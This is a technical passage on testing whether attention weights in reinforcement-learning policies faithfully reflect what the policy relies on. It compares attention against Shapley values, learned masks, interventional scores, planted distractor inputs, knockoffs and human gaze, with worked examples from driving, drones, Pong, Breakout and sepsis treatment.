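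The features that matter for an agent's value estimate can be very different from those that matter for its return. In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) against a perfect opponent, an agent that plays perfectly always draws, so its expected return is zero in every position. No square therefore contributes to the value estimate, even when the agent must block a line immediately to avoid losing. In such a position, the opponent's two marks in that line contribute most to the return.

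Beechey and colleagues point out that several earlier papers applied SHAP to the value function, which explains the agent's value estimates rather than its behaviour. The same confusion can arise with attention weights when the actor and critic share a layer, so it is worth comparing those weights with feature importance for both the policy and the value function.

They also prove that a feature's Shapley value for an action always averages to zero over the situations the policy encounters. For example, the direction's value for turning right is 0.25 at the first sign and −0.25 at the second. Comparing average attention shares with Shapley values therefore requires averaging the absolute Shapley values.

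### Faster approximations

Exact Shapley values are practical only for small problems. Beechey and colleagues present Minesweeper on a 4 × 4 grid, with 16 inputs and about 175,000 states, as close to the limit. In late 2025, Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed training two networks to approximate the values. One network receives a state with some inputs masked and learns to predict the policy's action probabilities. Many states look the same once masked, so its best prediction is their average, which is v(C). The other network learns to output the Shapley values φ̂ directly, by minimising the average of

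(v(C) − v(none) − Σ_{g in C} φ̂_g)²

over randomly drawn states and sets C. After training, a single run gives the values for every input.

On a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 inputs and 53 states, the mean squared errors fell below 0.01. Typical errors could still be as large as 0.1, which would be large compared with the credits of 0.25 in the road-sign example. In this small version, replacing the first network with one randomly drawn matching state halved the training time and gave more accurate values. On a version with 36 inputs and at least 280 billion states, training took about as many updates as on one with 24 inputs. But nobody can compute the exact values for the 36-input version, so the low training error shows only that the second network matches the first.

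A driving policy with five groups has only 32 combinations, so the sum can be computed in full. Averaging over matching situations is harder, because no two moments of driving have exactly the same measurements. Beechey and Şimşek name continuous inputs like these as an open challenge for their method.

### A mask learned after training

Bekkemoen and Langseth (2023), in *ASAP*, learn a mask over named inputs. They call it an attention map, but it isn't part of the policy. A separate network learns to produce it after the policy has finished training, while the policy itself stays frozen. The mask mixes each input with a baseline value:

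ŝ_j = g_j s_j + (1 − g_j) b_j

Here s_j is the real value of input j, b_j is its baseline value and g_j is the mask, between 0 and 1. If a vehicle is 15 metres away, the baseline is 100 metres and the mask is 0.8, the policy receives 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 100 = 32 metres.

For the baseline, Bekkemoen and Langseth use the state at the start of an episode. They avoid zeros because zero is impossible for some inputs, such as a person's height. The mask network minimises the sum over recorded states of

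‖π(·|s) − π(·|ŝ)‖² + λ₁ KL(p‖u) + λ₂ Σ_j g_j

The first term penalises any change in the action probabilities. The second sorts the states into a few clusters whose members share nearly the same mask. Here u gives the probability that a state belongs to each cluster, and p is a sharpened version of u. The third term pushes the mask towards zero. A mask value near 1 therefore marks an input whose difference from the starting value affects the action.

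Bekkemoen and Langseth tested the masks by letting the policies play with masked inputs. They compared ASAP with three standard methods: feature ablation, which replaces one input at a time; sampled Shapley values; and DeepLIFT, which traces the difference from the baseline back through the network. The table gives average scores over 100 episodes for three of their five tasks. In Flappy Bird, a bird must fly through gaps between pipes, and the policy receives 12 inputs describing the bird and the next three pipes.

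| Mask | Flappy Bird | Swimmer | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 480 | 306 | −73 |
| ASAP | 492 | 306 | −72 |
| Feature ablation | 2 | 177 | −75 |
| Shapley values | 10 | 89 | −80 |
| DeepLIFT | 13 | 294 | −74 |

The difference between 480 and 492 is within the noise, so ASAP's mask left performance in Flappy Bird intact, while the others destroyed it. In Acrobot and the two tasks not shown, all methods did about equally well.

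This comparison strongly favours ASAP. ASAP is trained to produce masks that preserve the action when used in the mixing formula, which is also what the test measures. Bekkemoen and Langseth acknowledge this, but note that ASAP, unlike the other methods, must use nearly the same mask throughout a cluster. The other methods produce importance scores that were never meant as mixing proportions. Bekkemoen and Langseth rescaled these scores to between 0 and 1, so an input with half the top score might reach the policy as the average of its real and baseline values. In Flappy Bird, one badly timed flap can end the game, so even a good ranking of the inputs could lead to a very low game score.

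The policy's own attention weights would have the same problem in this test. Softmax weights over 12 inputs average 1/12, so using them as a mask would replace most of the input with its baseline. A mask of 1 everywhere would match the unmasked score without explaining anything. A fairer test would keep the same number of top-ranked inputs under every method, replace the rest completely, and include a random ranking as a control.

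### An interventional score for robot policies

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, did include attention maps in their comparison. They fine-tuned and tested π0.5, one of the robot policies from the knockout experiments. Their interventional significance score for a token i is

ISS_i = E[Σ_t KL(π(·|X_t) ‖ π(·|X_t with token i replaced))]

where the replacement is the average token of the same type, and the KL divergence measures how different the two action distributions are. If both are normal distributions with the same fixed variance σ², it equals ‖μ − μ′‖² / 2σ², where μ and μ′ are the mean actions. The squared change in the action can then stand in for the divergence. This wouldn't work for a policy that might pass an obstacle on either side, since the average of left and right is straight ahead.

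Zhang and colleagues blur random parts of the camera images 100 times and score each region by averaging the squared change in the action over the trials that blurred it. This takes 5.18 seconds, compared with 0.079 seconds for one ordinary run of the policy, which already provides the attention weights.

They then altered the background in 1,000 episodes by changing its texture, its geometry or patches of the image. They measured how closely changes in each method's map followed changes in the action. Across the three kinds of alteration, the correlations were 0.78, 0.64 and 0.72 for their score, and 0.64, 0.49 and 0.56 for attention. They were 0.47, 0.33 and 0.40 for a simpler measure, the length of each token's vector.

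Attention therefore trailed by 0.14 to 0.16 but still followed the action fairly well. Some of the gap probably comes from the test's design, since the interventional score is itself an average of changes in the action. The test also measures whether a map changes at the right times, not whether it highlights the right places, so a map that always pointed to the wrong object could do well if it changed whenever the action did.

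In another test, Zhang and colleagues added noise to the background and compared the maps before and after. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps have the same pattern, was 0.995 for their interventional score and 0.959 for attention. But it was highest, at 0.999, for the length of the tokens, which followed the action least well, so stability is weak evidence of faithfulness. The test also favors the interventional score. Each trial blurs several regions at once, so even a useless region gets a positive score, and adding a similar amount to every region makes any two maps more alike.

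### How to read agreement and disagreement

A comparison between attention and another measure of importance is easier to interpret if we know how well the other measures agree with each other. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* found that several saliency methods agreed on which of two balls the agents favoured in a modified Pong, but that gradient and perturbation methods gave the displayed score more importance than methods that trace relevance back through the layers. It suggests that the less precise maps may credit the score display with importance that belongs to the paddle when the paddle is nearby. If two saliency methods disagree about the score display, a disagreement between attention and one of them is weak evidence about attention.

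The baseline value can also decide the result. Attention weights and gradients don't need one, but the other measures do, and each choice has drawbacks:

- The average of all recorded values can describe something that never happens. If half the cars are in the lane to the left and half in the lane to the right, the average car is directly ahead.
- The start of an episode is a real situation, but it may contain what the analyst wants to remove. If every drive begins with the brakes on behind a stopped car, ASAP's mask could be near zero whenever the policy brakes behind a stopped car later on.
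- An "empty" marker works well for vehicles if the policy often met empty slots in training, but there is no such thing as an empty road geometry.
- Values from another moment are realistic by themselves, but may not fit the other inputs.

Suppose attention ranks nearby vehicles first, and a removal test also ranks them first when the baseline is an empty road, but not when it is the start of the episode. The disagreement in the second case is due to the baseline, not to a fault in the attention weights.

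Correlated inputs cause a subtler problem. In the road-sign example, the car's policy uses only the direction, yet the direction and the distance each get a credit of 0.25 for the action. The method of Beechey and colleagues averages over situations that match the known inputs, and a distance of 10 miles always comes with an arrow to the right. SHAP instead draws the missing input independently of the known ones, which gives the direction 0.5 and the distance 0. An attention layer that put no weight on the distance would match only the SHAP result, but it would not be wrong.

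Drawing inputs independently is closer to reliance as defined earlier, because it changes one input while the others stay the same. But it creates combinations that never occur, such as an arrow to the right with a distance of 2 miles, and a neural network might respond to these in arbitrary ways. Beechey and colleagues prefer matching situations for this reason. Their version helps identify which information is enough to predict the action, but it can't show which of two correlated inputs the policy uses.

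Agreement between attention and another measure can also be misleading. Attention and gradients may agree partly because the attention weight is a factor in the gradient. If a car's radar and camera always match, attention and Shapley values could both rate them equally important, even though the policy would drive just as well without one of them.

A disagreement between attention and a removal test is much stronger evidence against the attention weights when neither the choice of baseline nor redundant inputs can explain it. Suppose nearby vehicles get 2% of the attention, but removing them lowers the braking probability by 0.8. If the drop is similar with two realistic baselines and no other group of inputs carries the same information, the low weight is misleading about what the policy relied on at that moment.

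## Testing attention on tasks where the relevant inputs are known

Gradients, Shapley values and removal tests all have faults, so none of them is a fully reliable standard for judging attention weights. A researcher can get a more reliable one by designing a task where the relevant inputs are known. A good policy has no use for an input that is pure noise, and a policy that succeeds must be using any input the task can't be done without. The researcher trains a policy on the task and checks whether its attention weights are high on the necessary inputs and low on the noise.

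In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) tested attention in a text classifier whose relevant inputs they knew. They labelled 12,000 beer reviews positive or negative at random, so nothing in the text could predict the label. They then changed every article to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. The classifier, a BiLSTM with an attention layer, got over 97% right, which it could do only by using the articles. Yet the articles received just 8.6% of the attention, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

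In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label. When the useful articles were in the second half, they received 12.0% of the attention on average over 11 training runs, while the useless articles in the first half received 12.6%.

The random labels are essential because, with the original labels, the classifier could have judged the reviews by words other than the articles, and a low weight on the articles would have been correct. A BiLSTM mixes information between words, so the result is less worrying for a policy that keeps its tokens separate. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing any explanation method before using it, by training a model that has to use a known feature and checking whether the method finds that feature.

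### Forty useless inputs

Senapati and Hanna (2026), in *A Simple Baseline for Learning Approximate State Abstractions in Factored State Spaces*, tested policies with named inputs by adding irrelevant inputs. The policies control simulated bodies in 12 DeepMind Control Suite tasks, such as making a walker run or an arm reach a target. Each policy receives the real measurements plus 40 distractors. Half of the distractors are random numbers that change at every step. The other half are fixed linear combinations of the agent's actions, so they respond to what the agent does but affect neither the reward nor the real measurements.

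Each input x_i has one learned parameter θ_i, which a sigmoid turns into a gate g_i. The policy and value networks receive g_i x_i in place of x_i. All gates start at 0.5, and training adjusts them using only the ordinary reinforcement learning objective, without penalizing open gates or indicating which inputs are useful.

Senapati and Hanna's gates are the same at every moment, so they can't explain a particular action. The same is true of the label-only weights that Bramlage and Cortese tried. *MaDi* (2023) instead computes a new mask for each observation. The fixed gates did about as well as MaDi's masks with one learning algorithm and better with another, perhaps because a mask that can change has more ways to overfit.

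Senapati and Hanna used three algorithms (SAC, TD3 and PPO) and ten seeds. They compared the gated policies with ungated policies that had the same distractors, and with policies that received only the real measurements. The distractors lowered the average return with all three algorithms, and the gates recovered much of the loss. For SAC and TD3, the test episodes used newly drawn distractors, with different ranges and different combinations of the actions. A policy that relied on the training distractors would probably have done badly in these episodes, so the good returns are indirect evidence that the gated policies mostly ignored the distractors.

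The gates were clearest on reacher-hard, in which an arm has to reach a small target. With SAC, all but two ended close to 0 or 1. On swimmer6, a harder task where the policy performed less well, the gates stayed at intermediate values, but the real measurements still ranked above the distractors. The results also depended on the algorithm. On hopper-stand, the gates became sharp with SAC but stayed diffuse with PPO.

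These gate values are averages over the ten seeds. An average near 0 or 1 means nearly all the runs agreed, but an average of 0.5 could mean that the gate stayed half open in every run, or that it closed in five runs and opened in the other five. For the same reason, the average ranking can be correct even when the ranking in some policies is wrong.

Sharp gates aren't necessarily correct either. In a smaller experiment, Senapati and Hanna found that a steeper sigmoid makes gates sharper, but that too steep a sigmoid can make them both sharp and wrong.

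Both networks receive the gated inputs, but only one of the two training losses adjusted the gates in the main experiments. Training the gates with the policy loss, training them with the value loss, and giving each network its own gates all worked about equally well. When both losses trained a single set of gates, the gates degenerated and returns fell almost to zero. Senapati and Hanna attribute this to conflicting gradients, which is consistent with the differences Garcin and colleagues measured between actors and critics. Sharing an attention layer doesn't always cause this failure. In Bramlage and Cortese's agents, the policy and value networks shared nearly all their layers, and the agents learned well. The choice of loss also affects how an open gate should be interpreted. If only the value loss trains the gates, an open gate shows that the input helps predict the return, but the policy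 network may still not use it.

### Trading a gate against its weight

To explain why the gates help, Senapati and Hanna analyse a model small enough to solve by hand. It has to predict y = mx + c from a real input x and a distractor d:

f = w₀ + w₁g₁x + w₂g₂d

The best fit has w₀ = c, w₁g₁ = m and w₂g₂ = 0. The data therefore determine the product of each gate and its weight, but not the gate. If the true slope m is 2, both of these models fit perfectly:

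| | Gate | Weight | Gate × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, real input | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Model A, distractor | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B, real input | 0.8 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Model B, distractor | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The two models give the same output for every input. Someone who looked only at the gates would conclude that model A relies mainly on the distractor.

Training doesn't pick among these solutions at random, however. In Senapati and Hanna's equations, each training step changes an input's weight and gate parameter by

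Δw = −α g E

Δθ = −α w g (1 − g) E

where α is the step size and E is the average of the prediction error times the input. Because E appears in both, dividing one by the other removes it, which leaves Δθ/Δw = w(1 − g). For small steps, it follows that

θ + exp(θ) − w²/2

keeps the same value throughout training. The gate therefore opens as the weight grows in size and closes as the weight shrinks, and it is at its lowest when the weight is zero.

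Suppose every gate and every weight starts at 0.5. A real input with a slope of 2 ends with a gate of 0.76 and a weight of 2.63, and one with a slope of 0.5 ends with a gate of 0.54. The distractor's weight falls to zero, but its gate falls only to 0.48. The gates rank the inputs correctly, much as they do on swimmer6, even though the distractor's gate stays about half open because its zero weight already removes its effect on the output.

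Senapati and Hanna conclude that the updates push the distractor's gate towards zero. In their equations, the gate does shrink while the distractor contributes too much, but it stops shrinking once the distractor's weight reaches zero. Their simulation of this model, with 50 random starts, shows that gates speed up learning, which doesn't require the distractor's gate to close. The nearly closed gates on reacher-hard must be partly due to features that the small model lacks. A deep network has many weights per input, and common optimisers rescale each parameter's steps separately, which breaks the relation between gate and weight.

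The ranking also depends on the inputs' units. If the real input is a length and the designer switches from metres to centimetres, the slope falls from 2 to 0.02. With the same starting values, the gate then ends at 0.48, level with the distractor's. Putting all inputs on a common scale before training avoids this. Multiplying each reported gate by the norm of that input's weight vector in the next layer also helps, and would give models A and B the same scores.

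### When the objective changes

Another way to create a known answer is to change the policy's objective while keeping the scene fixed. The drone policy in *Optimizing Energy and Data Collection in UAV-aided IoT Networks* receives the operator's preference as a separate token. A preference of (1, 0) means that only the amount of collected data counts, and (0, 1) means that only battery use counts. The other tokens hold the drone's state (its battery level and distance from the landing zone), a local map, and the position and remaining data of each device on the ground. Under (0, 1), the devices are irrelevant because the best flight is the shortest route to the landing zone.

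As described earlier, nearly all the attention went to the preference token under (0, 1). The devices should lose their weight there, but the paper's description of the design suggests that this weight should go to the drone's own token. That token contains the remaining flight time and the position of the landing zone, which the paper says a policy that only has to save battery should focus on.

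The policy can't be choosing moves from the preference token alone. The preference stays the same throughout the flight and the network has no memory, so a policy that used only this token would have the same move probabilities at every step. In one of the two scenarios, the drone starts at the landing zone, and the shortest flight is one step out and one step back. The policy reliably takes this route, so its moves must depend on the drone's state. The published attention maps come from the other scenario, where the drone must reach a separate landing zone, but the same argument applies there unless the shortest route is a straight line.

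More likely, the preference token collects spare weight. Softmax weights must sum to one, so once the devices stop mattering, their weight has to go to other tokens, and a token that never changes during a flight is a convenient place for it. The drone's state can still influence the action, because the last part of the network receives a separate output vector for the drone's token. The preference token may also have picked up information from the drone's token in the first attention layer.

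The flights provide better evidence about the devices than the attention maps do. The researchers tested the policy with 3 to 10 devices, on 100 random layouts for each number. Under (0, 1), it always kept battery use to the minimum, so the low attention weight on the devices under (0, 1) matches the policy's behaviour. The high weight on them under (1, 0) is less informative, because six of the nine tokens are devices and would get two thirds of the attention if the weights were uniform.

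So the shift in attention is a sign that the devices had become useless, but not that the policy had started to rely on the preference token to choose each move. A researcher could test this directly by replacing the drone's state with one from another position. If the move changes while the drone's token has almost no weight, the weights are misleading about the input that matters most.

*Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025) may contain a similar case. Its agents had to reach a target object, and in the full design most of the attention went to that object. A version that kept the background in its input gave it a lot of attention. The paper treats this as a failure to focus, but it doesn't test whether the background changed the agents' actions, so the attention to it may not have affected them.

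### Pong with a second ball

Two related studies built versions of Pong that reward different behaviour. Their agents have no attention layer. The studies use "attention" to mean a saliency score computed with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the network and divides it among the pixels. Researchers could still use the same games to test a policy with an attention layer.

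Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf (2024), in *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics*, trained 50 agents on each of three versions of Pong. The first is the ordinary game, the second adds another ball that brings no reward, and in the third the agent gains a point each time it hits the second ball and loses one each time it misses. Saliency was highest on the original ball for agents trained on the first two versions, and slightly higher on the second ball for those trained on the third.

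Beylier and colleagues then checked whether the agents' behavior matched the saliency. They set up 100 situations in which both balls reach the agent's side at the same time, too far apart for the paddle to hit both. Agents tended to go for the ball with the higher saliency. In the version where the second ball was worthless, agents still gave it some saliency and sometimes hit it.

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* measured how well the saliency scores separate agents in one two-ball version from agents in the other. Its statistic is about 0 when agents are as similar across groups as within them, and 1 when the groups are completely separate. With 50 agents per version, the statistic was 0.97.

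The worthless ball still carries information about the useful one, so the leftover saliency on it may not be a mistake by the agents, although both studies interpret it that way. Both balls start in the middle of the screen and move towards the same side, one upwards and the other downwards. Until one of them hits a paddle, you can work out the height of the useful ball from the height of the worthless one. The opponent's paddle also follows the useful ball, as in the Pong shortcut described at the start. An agent can therefore locate the useful ball from the ball itself, the worthless ball or the opponent's paddle, and nobody can say in advance how much a good agent should rely on each.

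A designer might also wrongly assume that the displayed scores are useless. Saliency on them was higher in the third version, so Beylier and colleagues repeated the two-ball test with every combination of displayed scores. The scores changed which ball the agents chose. Some agents preferred the original ball until their own score approached 40, then switched to the second. The game ends at 41 points, so they may have used the score to judge how much time was left.

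*Attention Trajectories* also includes a task in which an input becomes necessary. A simulated arm has to press one of four coloured buttons. If the buttons never move, the agent can learn their positions and doesn't need to look at them. Agents trained with moving buttons had higher saliency on the buttons than agents trained with fixed ones (ten agents per group, p = 0.009). A gradient-based check found a difference in the same direction but was inconclusive. The agents with moving buttons also performed far worse, averaging −4.5 compared with 76.4, so some of the difference in saliency may reflect how poorly they had learned the task.

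The study's most convincing result comes from an intervention in Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball. Agents trained with two algorithms that learn from a large store of past experience gave the bricks about 60% of the saliency, while agents trained with two other algorithms gave them about 20%. Changing the colour of the bricks made the first group almost unable to play but did not affect the second. Changing a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall had no measurable effect on either group. The saliency results therefore predicted which agents would fail, even though all but one of the algorithms had reached similar game scores.

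### Planting inputs in one's own task

Distractors should resemble the relevant inputs. *Automatic Noise Filtering with Dynamic Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds random numbers on a large scale. This method is simple, but noise may be easy for a policy to recognise. Bramlage and Cortese used copies of the game as distractors, and these did more harm than random signals.

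Statisticians use a stricter version of this idea, in which they compare each input with a knockoff, an artificial copy that has the same distribution and the same correlations with the other inputs but no influence on the outcome. They keep an input only if its importance score is clearly higher than its knockoff's. *Sequential Knockoffs for Variable Selection in Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) adapted this method to recorded decisions, where successive observations aren't independent. In hospital records of sepsis patients, the adapted method selected 3 of 47 variables. A policy trained on those three had an estimated return of 0.31, compared with −2.34 for one trained on all 47.

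For the driving policy with five feature groups, the test could go as follows:

1. Record the measurements of nearby vehicles on other drives. Feed them to the policy as a sixth group, with its own tokens and the same encoder as the real vehicles.
2. Train from scratch with this group in place, using at least five seeds. Adding it to a finished policy would only test how the policy handles unfamiliar inputs.
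3. Swap the fake vehicles for others and measure how much the action changes.
4. Compare the attention share of the fake vehicles with that of the real ones at the same moments.
5. In a separate training run, add an input that the policy can't do without. For example, a lamp could show at random which of two lanes earns a reward on each drive.

The third step is necessary because a policy may use an input that is useless for the task. For example, it may have learned to brake for fake vehicles. A high attention weight on them would then accurately reflect the policy's behavior, and a low weight would be misleading. The attention weights fail the test only if they don't match what the policy does.

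The lamp works like the random labels of Zhou and colleagues. A policy that ignores it picks the right lane half the time, so one that is right 97% of the time must be using it. The attention weight on the lamp should be high when the policy chooses a lane, unless it has a memory and attended to the lamp earlier.

If all six groups were equally likely to come last, the fake vehicles would have the lowest share in all five policies only once in 7,776 attempts. Passing the test is therefore unlikely to be luck, but it shows only that the weights can separate a fake group from real ones. Suppose one policy gives these results:

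| Feature group | Reliance | Attention share |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby vehicles | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Road geometry | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Traffic lights | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| The car itself | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Route | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| Fake vehicles | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The weights correctly put the fake vehicles last and get the order of the real groups exactly backwards.

Training also does less to make a policy distinguish between correlated inputs. Suppose the right steering angle depends only on the curve of the road, and the route has a correlation of 0.95 with that curve. A policy that steers by the route alone can account for 0.95², or about 90%, of the variation in the right angle, while one that steers by a distractor accounts for none of it. Relying on the route instead of the road therefore hurts performance only a little, much less than relying on a distractor would, and policies trained with different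 seeds may rely on different mixtures of the two. *From Causal Graphs to Markovian States* allows that its gates may keep redundant inputs open when they make the value easier to estimate, so an open gate there doesn't necessarily mean that the policy needs the input.

Some tasks have more than one correct set of relevant inputs to test attention against. Ma and colleagues call a set of inputs sufficient if it predicts both the average reward of each action and its own next values without the remaining inputs. This definition includes inputs that affect only later rewards, which a check of immediate rewards would miss. They prove that some optimal policy uses only a sufficient set, and that the smallest such set is unique if any state can follow any other. Radar and camera readings that always agree violate that condition, because a state in which they differ never occurs. Either sensor is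 then enough, and a policy could rely on either or both.

A researcher can make the test harder by adding fake inputs that correlate with the real ones. The fake vehicles could match the real vehicles on 95% of drives and be taken from a different drive on the other 5%, with collisions depending only on the real vehicles. Swapping each group separately would show how much the trained policy relies on it, and the attention weights would have to match how that reliance is divided between the groups. Correlated inputs are closer to real inputs than noise is, but the test covers only the correlation the researcher planted.

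## Checking attention against domain knowledge

Planting known inputs requires training a new policy, so researchers checking an existing policy usually compare its attention weights with what an expert would expect. *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (2026) presents a policy that recommends treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the attention plot for one patient, blood pressure has the largest weight during episodes of low blood pressure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control and Renewable Accommodation* (2024) reports that a policy for a power network gives more weight to pairs of nodes with more generators. Both patterns make sense, but they were judged by the people who built the policies, not by independent experts.

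Some authors draw a stronger conclusion from such a match. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) ranks the features behind another sepsis policy, without using attention weights. Urine output, a score for organ failure and the time since sepsis began ranked highest, as they did for clinicians. The paper takes this as a sign that the policy relies on meaningful physiological signals rather than spurious correlations. But a policy can also rely on a spurious correlation with a clinically meaningful variable. Urine output partly reflects the fluids that doctors have already given, so a policy could use it to copy their earlier decisions.

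### Distance and attention on a highway

Wan, Li and Kusari (2024), in *Demystifying the Physics of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Autonomous Vehicle Decision-Making*, expect a driving policy to attend to the closest vehicles and to any vehicle in direct conflict with the car's future path. Their simulated car drives on a straight three-lane highway and controls its own throttle and steering. It receives the position and velocity of up to six neighbours, the nearest vehicles ahead and behind in its own lane and in the lanes on either side. The attention layer follows Leurent and Mercat's design. Wan and colleagues tried one, two and four heads and analysed the version with two, which earned the most reward. They report that one head attends to all the neighbours and the other only to the vehicle directly ahead.

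They checked the effect of distance by plotting the weight on the leading vehicle in the target lane against that vehicle's distance during the ten seconds before each lane change. The weight was generally higher when the vehicle was closer, in all four kinds of lane change, and it varied more at short distances. They give plots but no correlation coefficients, so it's hard to tell how strong the relationship was or how it differed between the heads.

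The weights could have contradicted this expectation, but it was fairly easy to meet. Each vehicle's token includes its distance, so even an untrained network's weights would probably tend to rise or fall steadily with distance, and they might go in the expected direction half the time. The results for the four kinds of lane change also come from the same network, so they aren't four independent confirmations.

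As evidence for the expectation about conflict, Wan and colleagues show one move from the right lane to the middle lane. In both heads, the weight on the leader in the middle lane rises and peaks during the lane change, while the weight on the leader in the right lane falls. This pattern is hard to reconcile with a head that attends only to the vehicle directly ahead. They explain the fall by saying that the lane change doesn't directly affect the leader in the right lane. If that weight had risen, they could have said that a car pulling out must avoid hitting the vehicle in front. Both vehicles are in conflict with the car's path in some sense, so almost any pattern would have met the expectation. The softmax also forces some weights to fall when another rises.

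A policy's attention weights can resemble a careful driver's priorities even when it drives more riskily than a policy without attention. In 100 test episodes, the policies with attention generally spent more time within one second of a collision than the policy without it. The version with two heads was more cautious than those with one or four, but its closest calls were still closer than those of the policy without attention.

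The other result comes from an analysis that Wan and colleagues call causal. They ran statistical independence tests on the attention weights recorded before lane changes, which produced graphs of apparent influences between vehicles. Before a move to the left, the graphs linked the car to the vehicles ahead and behind in the left lane. The graphs also linked other vehicles to each other, and Wan and colleagues consider those links spurious.

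Wan and colleagues conclude that the vehicles in the target lane trigger the lane change. But their tests use only the attention weights, so the tests can't show whether the car's action depends on those vehicles. They turned to this analysis because they accept that attention weights can be unfaithful, but analysing the same weights has the same problem. They could have tested the conclusion by moving the follower in the left lane ten metres back and checking whether the car still changed lanes.

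### Atari agents and human gaze

A more direct check is to compare an agent's attention with where skilled people look. In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared Atari agents' attention with the recorded eye movements of expert players. The players had as much time as they needed for each frame and scored about 35 times as high as the human players in earlier reinforcement learning papers. To cover situations that agents get into but experts avoid, the researchers trained a network to predict where a person would look in any frame. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.562 with real gaze on new data.

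The agents have no attention layer. Their "attention" is the blur-based saliency map of Greydanus and colleagues. Guo and colleagues compared the maps with predicted gaze on 100 frames from each of six games. They used the ordinary correlation and also a divergence,

KL = Σ_i Q_i log(Q_i / P_i)

where Q_i is the share of predicted gaze at location i and P_i is the share of the agent's saliency there. The divergence is large when the agent neglects a place where people look. It penalises the agent much less for responding to other places as well.

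| Maps compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Untrained network and human gaze | 0.170 |
| Trained agent and human gaze | 0.320 |
| Trained agents from different seeds | 0.924 |

Training made the maps more like human gaze, but more than half of the final correlation was there before training. Untrained networks already respond to conspicuous shapes, and people look at those too. A correlation of 0.320 is also modest, accounting for only about a tenth of the variation. The agents' maps matched each other far more closely than they matched human gaze, so a map that stays the same across seeds may not match an expert's.

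As training progressed, an agent's similarity to human gaze and its game score rose together, with an average correlation of 0.813. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated. A control strengthens it, since the agents' similarity to a map of moving objects had a correlation of only 0.404 with the score. Guo and colleagues also compared finished agents trained with different algorithms, which avoids the problem of a shared trend. In that comparison, the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.631 over five games.

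Agents can match human gaze and still choose badly. Guo and colleagues found that, in the frames just before an agent lost a life, the maps were less like human gaze than usual in Montezuma's Revenge but more like it in Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest. In one Montezuma's Revenge example, the agent missed an enemy that a person would have looked at. One Ms. Pac-Man agent responded to the approaching ghost, as a person would, but still ran into it.

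Gaze also doesn't show everything an expert relies on. In Breakout, agents that valued distant rewards highly (γ = 0.9999) responded to the number of lives left, which people rarely look at because they remember it. Similarly, a driver who knows the route may go minutes without glancing at the navigation screen while still relying on the route. An attention layer that put a large weight on the route would not match that driver's gaze, even if it was faithful.

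### Plausible readings that failed a test

Guo and colleagues recommend using their comparisons to form hypotheses and then testing these by changing the game. They take this advice from *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, in which Atrey, Clary and Jensen also looked at how often researchers carry out such tests. They collected 46 claims about what an agent was doing from 11 of the 90 papers that cited four kinds of saliency map.

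| Kind of map | Claims | Claims that explain behaviour | Claims tested further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Blurring or other perturbation | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Masking whole objects | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Attention layers | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 3 |

Researchers watched further games for one of the three tests and changed the game itself for the other two. For example, they suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they put an extra pellet right next to that route. The agent did not eat the pellet and carried on as in training.

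Some of the other claims would be hard to test. One is that a Seaquest agent "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, and another is that a racing agent "celebrates" just before reaching its goal. Five of the nine claims about attention layers come from Mott and colleagues. They ran the interventions described earlier, but the survey lists no experiment for these five claims. One is that a Space Invaders agent places its attention like trip wires on both sides of its ship and dodges when a bullet crosses one.

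Atrey and colleagues propose a standard form for such claims: if certain objects are salient, the agent has learned a certain representation, which leads to a certain behaviour. They tested three claims of this form on agents without attention layers, using versions of Breakout and Amidar that let researchers edit the game state. Editing the state keeps the screen consistent with the rules, whereas blurring pixels may produce an image that the game could never show.

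In Breakout, a player can score quickly by sending the ball through a gap in the bricks, called a tunnel. The saliency map highlighted the tunnel, and a popular interpretation is that agents learn to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues tested this by moving the bricks sideways, which should move the highlight along with the tunnel. The highlight weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right, and moving the ball and paddle as well didn't restore the original pattern. The highlight therefore depended on the tunnel's position, which is evidence against a general ability to recognise tunnels. Recording where the agent sent the ball would have been a stronger test, because an agent could aim at a tunnel that the map doesn't highlight.

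In Amidar, a game that resembles Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its movement. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, reset it at intervals, replaced it with random numbers or made it count down from 3,000. The agent earned less reward, often because it died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. Across the four changes and three kinds of saliency map, the correlation between the changes in reward and saliency ranged from −0.10 to 0.29.

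This result partly supports the map, because the agent did depend on the displayed score, which most people would have called irrelevant. But the size of the saliency did not indicate how much harm a particular change would do. Some of that harm may also come from unfamiliarity, since a countdown from 3,000 never occurs in normal play.

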